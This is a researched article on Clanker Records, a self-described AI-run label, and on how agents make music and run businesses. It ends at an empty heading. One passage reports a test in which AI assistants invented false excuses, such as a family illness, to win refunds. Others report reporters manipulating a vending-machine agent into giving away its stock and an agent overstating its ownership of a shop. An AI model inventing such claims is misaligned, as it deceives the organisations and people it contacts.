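# Clanker Records and its claim to be a music label with no humans involved

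## What Clanker Records said and what reporters found

Clanker Records is a self-described record label that came to notice in May 2026, when it announced an album in an email to Music Ally, a music industry trade publication. "I run Clanker Records," the sender wrote, describing "an AI-operated music label" with "no humans in the creative or operational chain". The sender also said that it and the artists were AI. Simpson (2026) relayed the story on MusicRadar, a site for musicians, in *The artists are AI. I’m an AI agent. There are no humans*. At about the same time, the broadcaster Alan Cross quoted the email on his music blog in *The AI label is run by AI and only releases AI music*.

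An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. In *Prophet bots*, Hyde (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents make plans and use tools to carry them out, as well as generating text. An agent normally has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can switch it off. The published extracts from the email describe an agent but mention no operator.

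The email's sender claimed that AI would do all of a record label's work, from finding performers and paying for recordings to releasing and promoting them. The sender announced the "first fully AI-native label running a complete release" and distinguished it from human artists using AI as a tool, because AI would be "the artist, the label, the management, and the press contact".

The claim about artists is the least surprising part. An AI artist is a named performer whose recordings come from a song generator, a model that turns a text description or lyrics into a finished recording with vocals. Suno is one such generator, and The Fader's *A record label becomes the first to sign “AI music designer”* (2025) describes it as making fully formed songs from a user's prompt. But the label in that article, Hallwood Media, had signed a person, imoliver, who was behind some of the most-streamed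 songs on Suno. Hallwood's press release described imoliver as a "human music designer".

People also run labels full of AI artists. The newsletter Zinstrel, which has ties to the composition platform Versey.ai, surveyed about ten of these labels in 2026 in *AI Record Labels Are Proliferating. But What Are They?* Ryan Caplinger's RyRy Records went from one AI artist to fifteen in about a year, and Caplinger builds each one, including the songs, signature colours and album covers. Bobby Clark runs eight personas through Professor Jacket Music and reports earning more from their merchandise than from streaming. Some of the founders use stage names, but each label has a person who takes credit and discusses its plans, whereas Clanker Records' press contact denied being a person.

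It is harder to say whether it was the "first" of its kind. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people may only watch, went live at the end of January 2026. A week or two later, MusicRadar's *Give your agent a music career* covered Claw.fm, an online radio station where agents submit music and, according to its website, earn royalties. So the idea of agents putting out music was around three months old when the email arrived. Having an agent handle the record, the management and the press together may have been new. Neither Simpson nor Cross looked into whether anyone had done that before.

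### The album and its joke

The release was an album, *Straight Outta Crompton*, by CWA (Clankers With Attitude). "Clanker" is a mocking word for robots and AI software. It spread through *Star Wars*, where the 2005 video game *Republic Commando* introduced it as a slur against droids. According to Gizmodo, the word became mainstream in the summer of 2025, when people in viral videos used it against food-delivery robots and automated call-centre operatives, and then against generative AI. In The Public's Radio's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), the linguist Adam Aleksic says the word met a need because people were seeing more robots in everyday life.

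CWA parodies N.W.A, short for "N***az With Attitude", a rap group from Compton, California. *N.W.A's 'Straight Outta Compton' Turns 35* (Ducker, 2024) describes the group's *Straight Outta Compton* as one of the rare albums that changed the direction of hip-hop. N.W.A used a racial slur in their name, and CWA replaces it with the robot slur "clanker". *Star Wars* fans had long played on that word's closeness to real slurs, as Gizmodo notes, and some people refuse to use it for that reason.

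The track count may be a second, more pedantic joke. Cross gives thirteen tracks for the CWA album. The entry for N.W.A's record in the MusicBrainz public database, *Straight Outta Compton (explicit)*, lists ten tracks on the original 1988 LP and thirteen on the 1989 CD. (Ducker dates the album to 25 January 1989, so the sources don't quite agree on when it came out.) Someone, or some program, may have parodied the CD track for track, but the match could equally be coincidence. Neither Simpson nor Cross gives the song titles, which would probably settle it.

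Neither of them explains "Crompton" either. It is a place name in Greater Manchester, which might suggest that a British person chose it as a joke. This is weak evidence, since a language model could generate the name as a pun on Compton as easily as a person could.

The original is a slightly odd model for a label with nobody behind it. According to KALW (2007), a radio station in the San Francisco Bay Area, Eric "Eazy-E" Wright had the money to start a hip-hop label but needed talent. He teamed up with Dr. Dre, who brought in Ice Cube, and the group released the album on Wright's own Ruthless Records. KALW also quotes an admirer on how well Wright understood marketing himself and the group. Wright funded the label, ran it, performed in the group and did much of the promotion. The email claimed that a program handled a similar range of jobs, but the parts that Simpson and Cross quote don't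 mention funding.

### Agents first, people a week later

The label planned to release the album to AI agents first and to people later. Simpson found a countdown on its website that seemed to end at midnight "tomorrow (May 7)", which dates the article to 6 May 2026. According to Cross's first post, online by 7 May, agents would have a week to "listen", "discuss" and share the music on a network he calls "Molt", which must mean Moltbook. The post gave 15 May as the "meatbag release date".

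Those dates are consistent if midnight means the end of Thursday 7 May. Both releases then fall on a Friday, exactly a week apart, and labels around the world normally release new albums on Fridays.

The countdown is the only part of the story that Simpson reports seeing first-hand. The email and the exchange that followed reached MusicRadar through Music Ally, which had replied asking to hear the album and received a preview link. The link led to a CAPTCHA, a web test meant to let people through and block programs, of the kind where visitors click on the boxes that contain, say, buses. Music Ally passed the test and landed on a page that read "Get The F*ck Out".

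The label took a test designed to keep programs out and used it to identify and eject humans. It's a good joke and suits an album meant for agents, but a person could have thought of it as easily as an agent could. Going by Simpson's retelling, the test also kept Music Ally from hearing any music.

### How the claim hardened

Simpson did not fully accept the story. The article puts "label" in inverted commas, uses "apparently" three times, and follows the remark that this is reality in 2026 with "Or seems to be, anyway." Simpson ends by asking whether CWA would turn out to be "a pair of geeks having a laugh" or the KLF in disguise.

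The KLF were the British duo Bill Drummond and Jimmy Cauty, who had a run of dance hits around 1990 and are at least as famous for their stunts. In 1988, in a stunt closer to Clanker Records' claim, they reached number one in Britain as the Timelords with a single supposedly made by a car. In 1994 they burned a million pounds in cash. Simpson has no evidence for either suspicion and is plainly joking about the KLF, but it was reasonable to suspect a hoax. Later in the year, *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (Gomez Sarmiento, 2026) looked back on a string of quarrels about authenticity, including one in which people called an indie favourite a "psyop".

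In his first post, Cross asked instead what the point was. He suggested a proof of concept or a marketing gimmick and didn't choose between them. His headline presents the AI-run label as a fact, but the body of the post makes clear that the words come from a press release. The post probably doesn't independently confirm that the email existed, because Cross quotes only the same two passages as Simpson and may well have taken them from Music Ally. However, his post also includes the 15 May date and a mention of Molt, which don't appear in Simpson's article.

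By the day of the human release, Cross was no longer attributing the claim to the label. He wrote in *Today’s weirdest record release is from an AI-operated record label* that there were "no humans involved anywhere in the chain of command", without putting those words in quotation marks. He now objected that the whole thing solved "a problem that doesn’t exist", which assumes it was real.

The wording had also changed, which seems to matter more than the missing quotation marks. A "creative or operational chain" covers who makes the records and who runs the business from day to day, while a chain of command covers who gives the orders. Saying that no human is in the chain of command rules out even an owner who started the agent and could stop it, and the email, as quoted, did not claim that. In nine days, a hedged report of an unverified statement had become a stronger claim stated as fact,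 and neither writer had published any new evidence about who was behind the label.

In the same blog post, Cross writes that bots are listening to the album, reviewing it and commenting on it. That could be true, since agents post comments on Moltbook. But he doesn't quote a review or say where he saw one. The post is a short, exasperated piece and not an investigation, so it is weak evidence on this point.

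### What is still unknown

As of early December 2026, no person or company is known to operate Clanker Records. It is also unknown which language model the agent ran on (if there was an agent), which song generator made the tracks, who paid for them, and whether anyone read the email before it went out. Neither Simpson nor Cross describes how any of the songs sound.

It isn't certain that the album reached the public. Cross wrote on the announced day as though it had, but he doesn't mention playing it, and no copy has since turned up on a streaming service. The lack of a copy is weak evidence, because the label could have put the album only on its own website or taken it down again. To get it onto the main streaming services, the label would ordinarily have needed a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to those services and passes back the royalties. It isn't known whether Clanker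 Records had one.

Any play counts that surfaced would need careful interpretation. The music industry worries about artificial streaming, in which plays come from automated or paid activity rather than from people choosing to listen. That distinction is unusually hard to make for a label that openly seeks an audience of bots.

### Three readings of "no humans"

Whether the claim is true depends a lot on what counts as human involvement. People can be involved before an agent starts, by choosing its goal, accounts, money and tools (human set-up), or while it is running, by approving, correcting, choosing or acting in its place (human intervention).

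In the strictest sense, "no humans" means that nobody gave the agent the goal of running a label, opened its email account or put up the money. This is very hard to believe of any label, because someone has to start the program and pay for the computing. Even an agent launched by another agent should eventually lead back to a person's account. Cross's phrase "chain of command" comes close to this claim, but the email does not.

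A more modest reading is that somebody set the agent up and then didn't intervene during the run. "Operational chain" most naturally means this, and this reading gives the claim a real chance of being true. But the claim would still be false, strictly speaking, if the operator approved a single press email or dealt with a single website that the agent couldn't get through.

The claim could also mean that no person chose the songs, the lyrics, the band name or the joke. That is a different question from whether people were involved only in the set-up or also intervened later. Suppose someone tells an agent to start a record label, release a robot parody of N.W.A and alert the press, and then doesn't intervene. The project's best idea still came from a person. If the instruction is only to start a label and get people talking, the agent might do all the creative work, including coming up with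 CWA and writing every lyric, but still need the operator to prove their identity to a distributor and pay the fee.

The email says there was no human involvement, "creative or operational", so it would be false of either label. It would be true only if the operator's instructions were loose enough that the parody was the agent's own idea, and if nobody then intervened from the first song through the release. No reporter has published the agent's instructions or any record of its run.

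## How an AI agent can make an album

It is impossible to retrace how the label made *Straight Outta Crompton* because no published account identifies the tools it used. Checking whether an agent could have made a similar album with the software available in spring 2026 is a weaker but still useful test of the creative half of the label's claim.

The closest published case came about five weeks before the email. *April Fools 2026* (Penn, 2026) describes turning thirteen issues of a newsletter into a country album with an agent's help. Penn gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the issues, a recipe for composing songs and checklists on good lyrics, which drew on AI-written reviews of ten years of research. The agent wrote a composition for each issue, Suno's v5.5 model generated the sound, and the agent then made the album cover. Penn thought the compositions were decent but heard "weird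 audio artifacts". Penn doesn't say how many versions each song took or who operated Suno, so the case shows an agent doing much of the work but not necessarily all of it.

### From a concept to a cover

Making an album this way takes roughly eight steps. An agent can do most of them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Can an agent do it alone? |
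|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and artist name | A goal, such as starting a label | A theme, a band name and an album title | Yes, with its own language model |
| Lyrics | The concept and any rules about style | Thirteen texts with marked verses and choruses | Yes, with its own language model |
| Style description | The concept and lyrics | A short text on genre, voice, mood and instruments | Yes, with its own language model |
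| Generation | Lyrics and style description, sometimes with a reference recording | Several finished recordings of each song | Yes, through a song generator's API or a model on its own computer |
| Selection | All the versions of a song | One version to release | Yes, but it may choose badly |
| Track order | The thirteen chosen recordings | A running order | Yes |
| Mastering | The recordings in order | Files with consistent loudness and tone | Mostly: software can match loudness, but judging tone takes listening |
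| Cover art | A description of the image | A square picture | Yes, through an image generator's API |

The first three steps involve only text, which a language model produces easily, though not always well. Oliver McCann, the person behind imoliver, told the Associated Press (2025) that AI lyrics "tend to come out quite cliche and quite boring", and he prefers to write his own. Lukas Rams, who makes songs for an AI band called Sleeping With Wolves, named "neon" and "shadows" as signs of AI-written lyrics. The sample lyrics in Google's developer guide *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* have a "neon glow" in the first line and a shadow in the third, though Google doesn't say who or what wrote them.

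A parody avoids some of this trouble because it has an original to work from. If CWA's thirteen songs mirror the thirteen on N.W.A's CD, the agent (or person) also had a track order from the start.

Mastering is the final adjustment of a recording before release. An agent has less to do than a studio engineer would, because song generators return a finished stereo mix rather than separate instruments. It mainly has to keep one track from sounding much louder or duller than the next.

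### How a song generator works

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, and generating it one number at a time would be slow. Most generators therefore work on a compressed version and turn it back into sound at the end. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. An encoder cuts one second of audio, which is 32,000 numbers, into 50 frames. It replaces every frame with four tokens, and a token can be any of the 2,048 patterns stored in a table. The first token is the closest match to the frame, the second is the closest match to what the first missed, and the last two make finer corrections.

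One second of music is then 50 × 4 = 200 tokens, and a three-minute song is 36,000. Newer designs need fewer. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system, uses a single stream of 25 tokens per second, or 4,500 for the same song. Its tokens keep the words and the pitch, and a second model fills in the rest of the sound.

A language model can continue a string of audio tokens much as it continues a sentence. *Muse* (2026) adds 16,384 audio tokens to the vocabulary of a Qwen language model so that style descriptions, lyrics and sound can share one sequence. At each step, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it, and the software draws one. A decoder converts the finished string into a waveform. Because the draw is usually random, the same lyrics and description can produce a different song every time, so people who use these tools end up with many versions.

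The other main approach is diffusion. Here the compressed song is a latent representation, which consists of ordinary numbers and not entries from a table. Flow matching, a closely related method, is perhaps the easiest to follow. During training, the software blends the latent of a real song with random noise:

blend = (1 − t) × noise + t × song

A network takes the blend, the value of t, the lyrics and the style description as input, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the song. To generate a new song, the software starts with pure noise at t = 0 and follows the network's predictions in small steps until t = 1. The lyrics and style description influence every step. Each step usually updates the whole song at once, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that systems of this kind can produce full songs in seconds.

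Several recent systems use both methods, with a language model as planner and a diffusion or flow model as renderer. In *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), the planner expands a simple request into a blueprint with lyrics, captions and other details, and the renderer turns the blueprint into audio. The planner therefore covers the second and third rows of the table by itself. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a weakness in this design. The renderer trains on clean plans taken from real songs, but in use it has to work from the planner's imperfect ones.

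Some taste goes into these models before any agent calls them. Of the 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026 in the tutorial's comparison, 11 had a training stage based on preferences or rewards. Developers use this kind of training because listeners can recognise an unstable voice or a poor melody more easily than a programmer can define one. Gong and colleagues instead used signals from inside the model, without human preferences. With either method, the generators learned from enormous collections of existing recordings, so "no humans in the creative chain" can only sensibly refer to the making of this album.

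### Generators an agent can call

Google's current music generator, Lyria 3.5, suits an agent well. A request can contain a description, lyrics with section labels, instructions for particular moments in the song and up to ten images. The API returns a song of a couple of minutes as an MP3 or WAV file, with the lyrics. ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, also lets an agent request a section-by-section plan of the song, edit it and send it back for rendering.

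Not all of these versions were available when Clanker Records announced its album, but usable ones were. Google had already opened Lyria 3 Pro to developers as a preview, and its *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* gives a maximum track length of about three minutes. ElevenLabs added the second version of its model to its API in June, and its *Introducing Music v2* contrasts that version with an earlier model that worked from prompts.

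It is less clear how an agent would use Suno. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), the chief executive's announcement of 9 September, presents three models: v6 for precise work, v6-wild for less predictable results, and v6-mini, which is free. Users can ask for changes in plain language, such as replacing one word of a lyric or giving the chorus to a gospel choir. The announcement mentions subscriptions but no API, though an agent that can operate a browser might not need one. Suno also plans to retire its earlier models. If CWA's songs came from Suno in May, nobody will then be able to run the label's prompts through the same model.

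An agent can also avoid outside services by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. ACE-Step 1.5, released in February 2026, makes songs up to ten minutes long. It needs less than 4 GB of graphics memory, which many home computers have, and it scored above most commercial generators on common automatic measures. *HeartMuLa* (January 2026) accepts lyrics, a style description and a reference recording, and can give the verse and chorus different styles. YuE2, released in September, writes an editable score before producing the audio, but its licence excludes commercial use, which would be a problem for a label that wants to sell records.

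In May 2026, an agent with a modest computer could have generated all thirteen tracks without opening an account with a music company.

### Choosing among the versions

McCann has said that he can't sing or play an instrument. He writes lyrics and listens to what the generator produces. According to the Associated Press, he often makes up to 100 versions of a song, re-prompting the generator until he is satisfied. Scott Smith, who runs an AI band called Pulse Empire, writes lyrics in ten minutes and then spends up to eight or nine hours generating versions. When Hallwood signed imoliver, its representative described him as "at the intersection of craftwork and taste", in a statement carried by The Fader. It makes sense for a label to advertise an artist's taste when a generator does the singing and playing.

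To work on McCann's scale, an agent would generate 100 versions of each of 13 songs, or 1,300 recordings. ACE-Step 1.5 takes less than ten seconds per song on an RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming, so it could generate them all in under four hours. A person would need 65 hours to listen to them at three minutes a song. An agent that could judge the recordings without playing them in real time would have a large advantage over McCann.

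An agent has trouble judging the songs it generates. It can transcribe the vocals and compare them with the lyrics, which should catch missing or garbled words. It can also use a model that scores how well a recording matches its description, or one trained to predict listeners' ratings. These checks help filter out bad songs but may not reliably identify good ones. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the field's default automatic measure, the Fréchet Audio Distance, correlates weakly with people's musical preferences. Researchers are building better measures and checking them against listeners' judgments, but they haven't settled on a standard one, particularly for full songs with lyrics. The tutorial also warns that a generator and a scoring program can share a blind spot if both rely on the same underlying model of how text relates to sound. An agent that picks the highest-scoring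 song out of 100 could then keep choosing songs with a fault that neither program can detect.

McCann also hears what is wrong with one version and changes the prompt for the next, so an agent in his place would need to diagnose faults as well as rank recordings. Several research groups have built agents that review and revise their own music, though mostly as notation rather than sound. *CoComposer* (2025) divided composition among five agents, one of which reviewed the result against music theory. Its music was better than that of earlier teams of agents but worse than that of MusicLM, a Google audio generator from 2023. The language models in that test, including GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

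*Libretto* (2026) gives an agent firmer feedback. The software measures a piece's rhythm, harmony, melody, texture, form and variation, and compares the results with a collection of real music. The agent can then see where its piece is unusual, look up relevant examples and revise without human help. But a piece can fall within the normal range on every measure and still be dull, and notation leaves out how a singer sounds. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of agents that make creative work, likewise notes that an agent can check structure early, from the notation, but that timbre and expression "still require listening after rendering". The survey includes one system, RIME, that edits finished audio and uses repeated listening feedback, which is closer to what McCann does.

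*ARRANGE* (Tan and Tan, 2026) describes a system that helps a composer add a sung line to a piano recording. An agent makes the edits, and the composer approves each stage. Tan and Tan gave five language models 16 requests to revise an arrangement, such as bringing the strings in two bars later. The models made exactly the right change in 83% to 98% of attempts when they chose from a fixed set of commands, and in 33% to 69% when they rewrote the whole plan without the system's instructions.

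A second test used 15 corrections from the composer's sessions. Most described something that sounded wrong and left the fix to the model. Three Claude models produced an acceptable fix in only 42% to 47% of attempts, even with the structured version of the score. If asking a justified question counts as a success, the figures rise to between 53% and 69%. So these models were good at carrying out precise instructions but much less reliable at working out what a complaint called for. In every case, a person had already noticed the problem, whereas an agent working alone would have to notice it itself.

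Tan and Tan also compared ways of picking a key to suit a particular voice. For six copied voices, language models suggested keys that were on average 4.0 to 7.4 semitones higher than the composer's choice. Twelve semitones make an octave, and a singer pushed up by seven would probably sound strained. A simple rule based on the melody's highest note was off by only 1.33 semitones on average. The test used one listener and one 15-second excerpt, and it covered one narrow decision, but it suggests that an agent's musical judgement may be weaker than its other abilities when it depends on the ear.

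People aren't perfectly consistent judges either. The composer rated vocal strain about seven points lower on average when he heard the same 52 recordings in ordered sequences than when he heard them individually. McCann might well pick a different favourite out of 100 if he heard them in a different order.

None of these experiments had a person and an agent choose from the same recordings and then had other listeners pick the choice they preferred. That direct test seems inexpensive to run. Until someone runs it, the safest conclusion is that an agent can select its own tracks but may do it worse than an experienced person. This matters less for Clanker Records than it might seem to, because the email didn't promise good songs, and an agent that kept the first version of every track would still have made an album.

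### Claw.fm's agents and their wallets

Claw.fm, the radio station for music by agents, shows how little supervision such a process needs. It launched on Product Hunt on 10 February 2026. Its developer, known only as Ben, built it for agents that run on OpenClaw, a program people install on their own computers. An agent's owner tells it to read a skill file, which contains instructions for a particular task, and the agent follows them. Ben says the agent can start with free command-line music tools, or use commercial AI music models if the owner provides access keys.

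*Claw Fm*, a version of the skill file in the online directory ClawHub, describes a daily routine for the agent. The agent checks whether it has already submitted a track that day, generates one in the style of its existing tracks, makes a cover, submits both and records the date. The suggested song model is MiniMax's music-01, which needs a reference recording. The suggested image model is FLUX, with "no text no letters" added to every cover prompt to avoid visual glitches.

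The routine has no step for comparing versions or listening to the track. Selection happens after release, when the station ranks songs by "plays, likes, tips and buys", as quoted in MusicRadar. Letting the agent release whatever it makes and leaving the selection to the audience is one way to make music without a person in the studio.

People still do the initial set-up. Wieduwilt, in *CLAW·FM launches the first radio station where AI agents create, upload*, writes of "zero human intervention" and then explains that users install OpenClaw, configure the skill file and create a cryptocurrency wallet. The two statements are compatible only if "intervention" excludes this set-up. A program could generate its own wallet, but the wallet would be empty and the first submission costs one cent, so somebody would have to put money in.

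The wallet also helps to answer who gets paid. Listeners tip in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and the station splits each tip three ways. From a $10 tip:

- $7.50 goes to the artist
- $2.00 goes into a royalty pool, which the station shares out by number of plays
- $0.50 goes to the platform

The artist also gets a little of the pool back. If its songs accounted for 1% of all plays, its share of that $2.00 would be two cents. According to ClawHub's version of the file, artists keep 95%, which may combine the first two amounts, $7.50 and $2.00. If so, the 95% goes to artists as a group, and the one who earned the tip gets closer to 75%.

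Accounts differ on who "the artist" is. Ben wrote in a launch comment, reproduced on hunted.space's *claw.fm* page, that the 75% "goes directly to the agent". Wieduwilt says that it goes to the agent's owner. The money goes to a wallet address, and anyone with the wallet's private key can spend it. The agent needs the key to pay for submissions, so it can spend the $7.50 while it is running. But the person who created the wallet normally has the key too, and can empty the wallet or switch off the agent, so in practice the largest share belongs to the owner.

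A security review on ClawHub warns that the agent could post comments, publish tracks and run up small charges "under the user's wallet identity". It recommends a spending cap or the user's confirmation before any paid submission. With a cap, the owner would be involved only during set-up. Confirming each payment would be human intervention, so the owner could no longer say that the agent worked alone.

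### The choices a prompt can hide

The creative half of Clanker Records' claim was technically possible in May 2026. An agent could have invented CWA, written the lyrics, generated and chosen the recordings, put them in order and made a cover without a person approving anything. Penn's album came close to this a month earlier, and agents on Claw.fm had a routine for releasing songs every day.

But an operator's prompt could have supplied much more than the idea of the parody. Penn gave Claude Code standards for good lyrics before it wrote any. A prompt can also set the rules for selection, for example by telling the agent to make twenty versions of each song and keep the one with the clearest vocals. The agent would then make every choice using a person's standards. Such an instruction would be human set-up, not human intervention, so it wouldn't show in the agent's later work unless the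 operator published the prompt. It could also affect who owns the songs, since copyright depends partly on how much a person contributed.

If an operator gave the agent a one-line goal and later only chose between two versions of the title track, they would have contributed far less than Penn did, but that choice would still make the email's claim false.

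## How an AI agent can run a label's business

A label with thirteen finished tracks and a cover still has to plan the release, set a budget, build a website, write to the press, answer journalists, post on social media and keep the books. A project listed by TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, offers to automate much of this, along with royalties, grant applications and bookings. The listing is an advertisement and gives no results. It describes the project as "the first agentic music label", which is close to how Clanker Records described itself.

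Nearly all of this work is reading, writing and filling in forms, which suits a language model. Clanker Records has published nothing about how it handled this work, so the evidence has to come from agents that ran other businesses.

### From a goal to a sent email

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer runs it inside a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, with a note on what each tool does. The model reads the goal, its own notes and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a request to use one tool, for example to send an email to a particular address. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again with the longer record. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the program stops it.

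Bottleneck Labs, a company that gives agents real businesses to run, described an agent named Saul in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. Saul worked for 24 hours and made 1,129 tool calls, or about one every 77 seconds. It took in 320.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 284,000 per tool call. Most of those tokens were probably the same history, reread at every step.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the log of the agent's work gets too long, the program drops or summarises the older parts, and the agent has to rely on notes it saved earlier. If it doesn't look up the right note, it will act without that information.

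An agent with a goal such as "get press for the album" could have handled the correspondence with Music Ally in five steps:

1. It searches the web for publications that cover music and AI, and saves Music Ally to its notes.
2. It opens Music Ally's website and looks for a contact address, which trade publications usually print.
3. It writes the email and calls the mail tool. The tool confirms that the message has gone, and the agent notes the date.
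4. Music Ally replies. The program starts the agent again and shows it the reply together with its notes on the first email.
5. It recognises a request to hear the album, finds the address of the preview page in its files and sends the link.

Coding agents can easily build a small web page like the preview page, with its CAPTCHA and the rude message behind it. The last step may not have needed an agent, since an automatic reply could have sent the same link to everyone who wrote in.

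The fourth step is needed because an agent doesn't run between steps, and a timer or an incoming message has to start it again. In a later Bottleneck Labs trial, most of the agents set themselves long pauses, and one running on a model called Muse was paused for more than 40 hours out of 72, too long for a journalist on a deadline to wait.

Current agents can keep up a correspondence. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline for claims had passed. They could read the live web, but Vals AI intercepted their outgoing emails and simulated the recipients' replies. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to one MP's office and one to the press.

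Some of the assistants wrote false explanations. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about an illness in the user's family and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up excuses for why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. An AI agent that invents reasons when seeking a refund could also invent facts about a record label when working as its press officer.

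Incoming mail carries a different risk, because strangers' messages go into the same record that the model uses to decide what to do. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents in real businesses, supplied the technology for an AI-run vending machine. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt. If a label's agent answers journalists, they could talk it into giving away unreleased songs, although Clanker Records' CAPTCHA page would have offered decent protection against this.

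### Four radio stations with $20 each

The closest comparison to Clanker Records is a set of radio stations, also run by Andon Labs. The company posted the stations' results on 13 May 2026, after CWA's planned release to agents and two days before its planned release to people. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) calls the stations the company's first attempt at a media business. Like a label without physical records, an AI-run station needs nobody to stock shelves or open the door.

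Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each got one radio station. According to Barrett Media (2026), a trade publication on broadcasting, each model started with $20 and was told to build a radio personality and turn a profit. The models chose the music, planned the programmes, dealt with listeners and managed the money for about six months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* adds that they also had to find their own sponsors.

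The stations earned a few hundred dollars in total. Even $400 would be only about $17 per station per month. Gemini's station sold the only real sponsorship, for $45, so most of the revenue must have come from something else. Barrett Media's word "real" matters because an agent can thank a sponsor on air whether or not the sponsor exists. A label's agent could also announce a partnership or a sold-out release that never happened, and a reader would have to ask the other party to find out.

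The Decoder describes the four stations as having entirely different personalities and rates the results from competent to unhinged. Claude's station, Thinking Frequencies, spent its budget on protest songs, and its presenter tried to quit on air. Barrett Media concludes that the models couldn't reliably earn money, win sponsors or keep their programming consistent.

These differences may not reflect the four models themselves, because each model ran only one station, and an agent's early choices stay in its record and influence later ones. A second Claude station might have played love songs. The trial is better evidence of what the stations had in common, which is that they stayed on air for months and earned very little.

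Clanker Records' known activity is a website with a countdown, an email, a reply and an album, all within about ten days. An agent that can fill half a year of airtime can probably do this much smaller amount of work. The published parts of the email contain no claim that the label made any money.

### A shop whose "owner" is a program

Andon Labs' best-known trial is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 with an agent named Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease and, according to the launch post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". Co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000.

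NBC News reports that Luna researched the neighbourhood, decided what to sell, haggled with suppliers and ordered the stock. It also arranged the shop's internet service, rubbish collection and security system. It posted job listings, held phone interviews and hired two full-time workers.

Its mistakes were mostly failures to consider people's physical circumstances and days off. It booked the delivery of an internet router for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked Leah Stamm, its main human contact at Andon Labs, to be there to set it up. Another mistake appears in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. According to a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven until the staff pointed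 out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

A label that sells only files would avoid most of these errors, but its agent could still lose track of a release date or a promise to a journalist, as Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker only after they had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the policy itself, but the employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), which summarises a report in *Time*. Luna needed a reminder of the rules before it acted. The reminder probably came from a person, and if so, a human intervened in one of the most serious decisions a manager makes.

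Luna does not own Andon Market in the ordinary sense of owning a business. Andon Labs signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The shop's website nevertheless calls Andon Market "San Francisco's first AI-owned retail store" and gives Luna the title of "Owner". An introduction in Luna's name reads "I'm an AI — and I own this store", and credits Luna with every product, every hire and every decision about how the shop looks.

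Luna retreats to a weaker claim in its own blog post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. Replying to sceptics on Hacker News, a technology forum, Luna argues that what matters is whether it "owns the outcomes", and says it does. If the shop fails, though, the losses will fall on Andon Labs, which supplied the money and owes the rent.

In the post, Luna reports making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell local art on consignment and changed the staff schedule. It took other matters to "the Board", including a broken checkout tool, missing capabilities and uncertainty about strategy. It couldn't open accounts on sites such as Hacker News, even with permission. One of the sceptics had asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, but Luna's reply gave only examples.

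The website shows that an agent can misdescribe its own business without anyone planning a hoax. A language model with instructions to promote an AI-run shop will write good promotional copy, and "AI-owned" is catchier than "AI-managed, under a lease held by a start-up". The line about "no humans" in Clanker Records' email could have come about the same way. An agent may also have no information about what its operator did before it started, beyond what its prompt and files contain.

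### No human decision-makers

Petersson told Fortune that the company's businesses have zero human "decision-makers", which is a more careful claim than saying they have no humans. The agent chooses what to sell and whom to hire, and people do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found this division of labour at the store, where the store lead, Felix Johnson, and other attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves while Luna handled prices, stock and suppliers.

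The distinction is good but doesn't quite fit the company's own shop. Before Luna began, people had decided to open a shop, chosen its city and street, and set a spending limit. Andon Labs also promised that no one's livelihood would depend "on an AI’s judgment alone", adding "For now." If that promise still held in August, someone at the company had a say in the dismissal.

In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, the founders also describe "monitoring every interaction" to measure how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. This monitoring becomes human intervention only when someone reads the record and corrects the agent, and outsiders can't easily tell when that happens.

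For a digital label, the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Nobody has to stock shelves or plug in a router, so once people stop making decisions there may be nothing left for them to do. "No humans in the operational chain" is therefore a more reasonable claim for Clanker Records than it would be for Andon Market. The claim is also easier to undermine, because anyone found to be involved in the label's work would probably be making decisions.

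### Do newer agents run businesses better?

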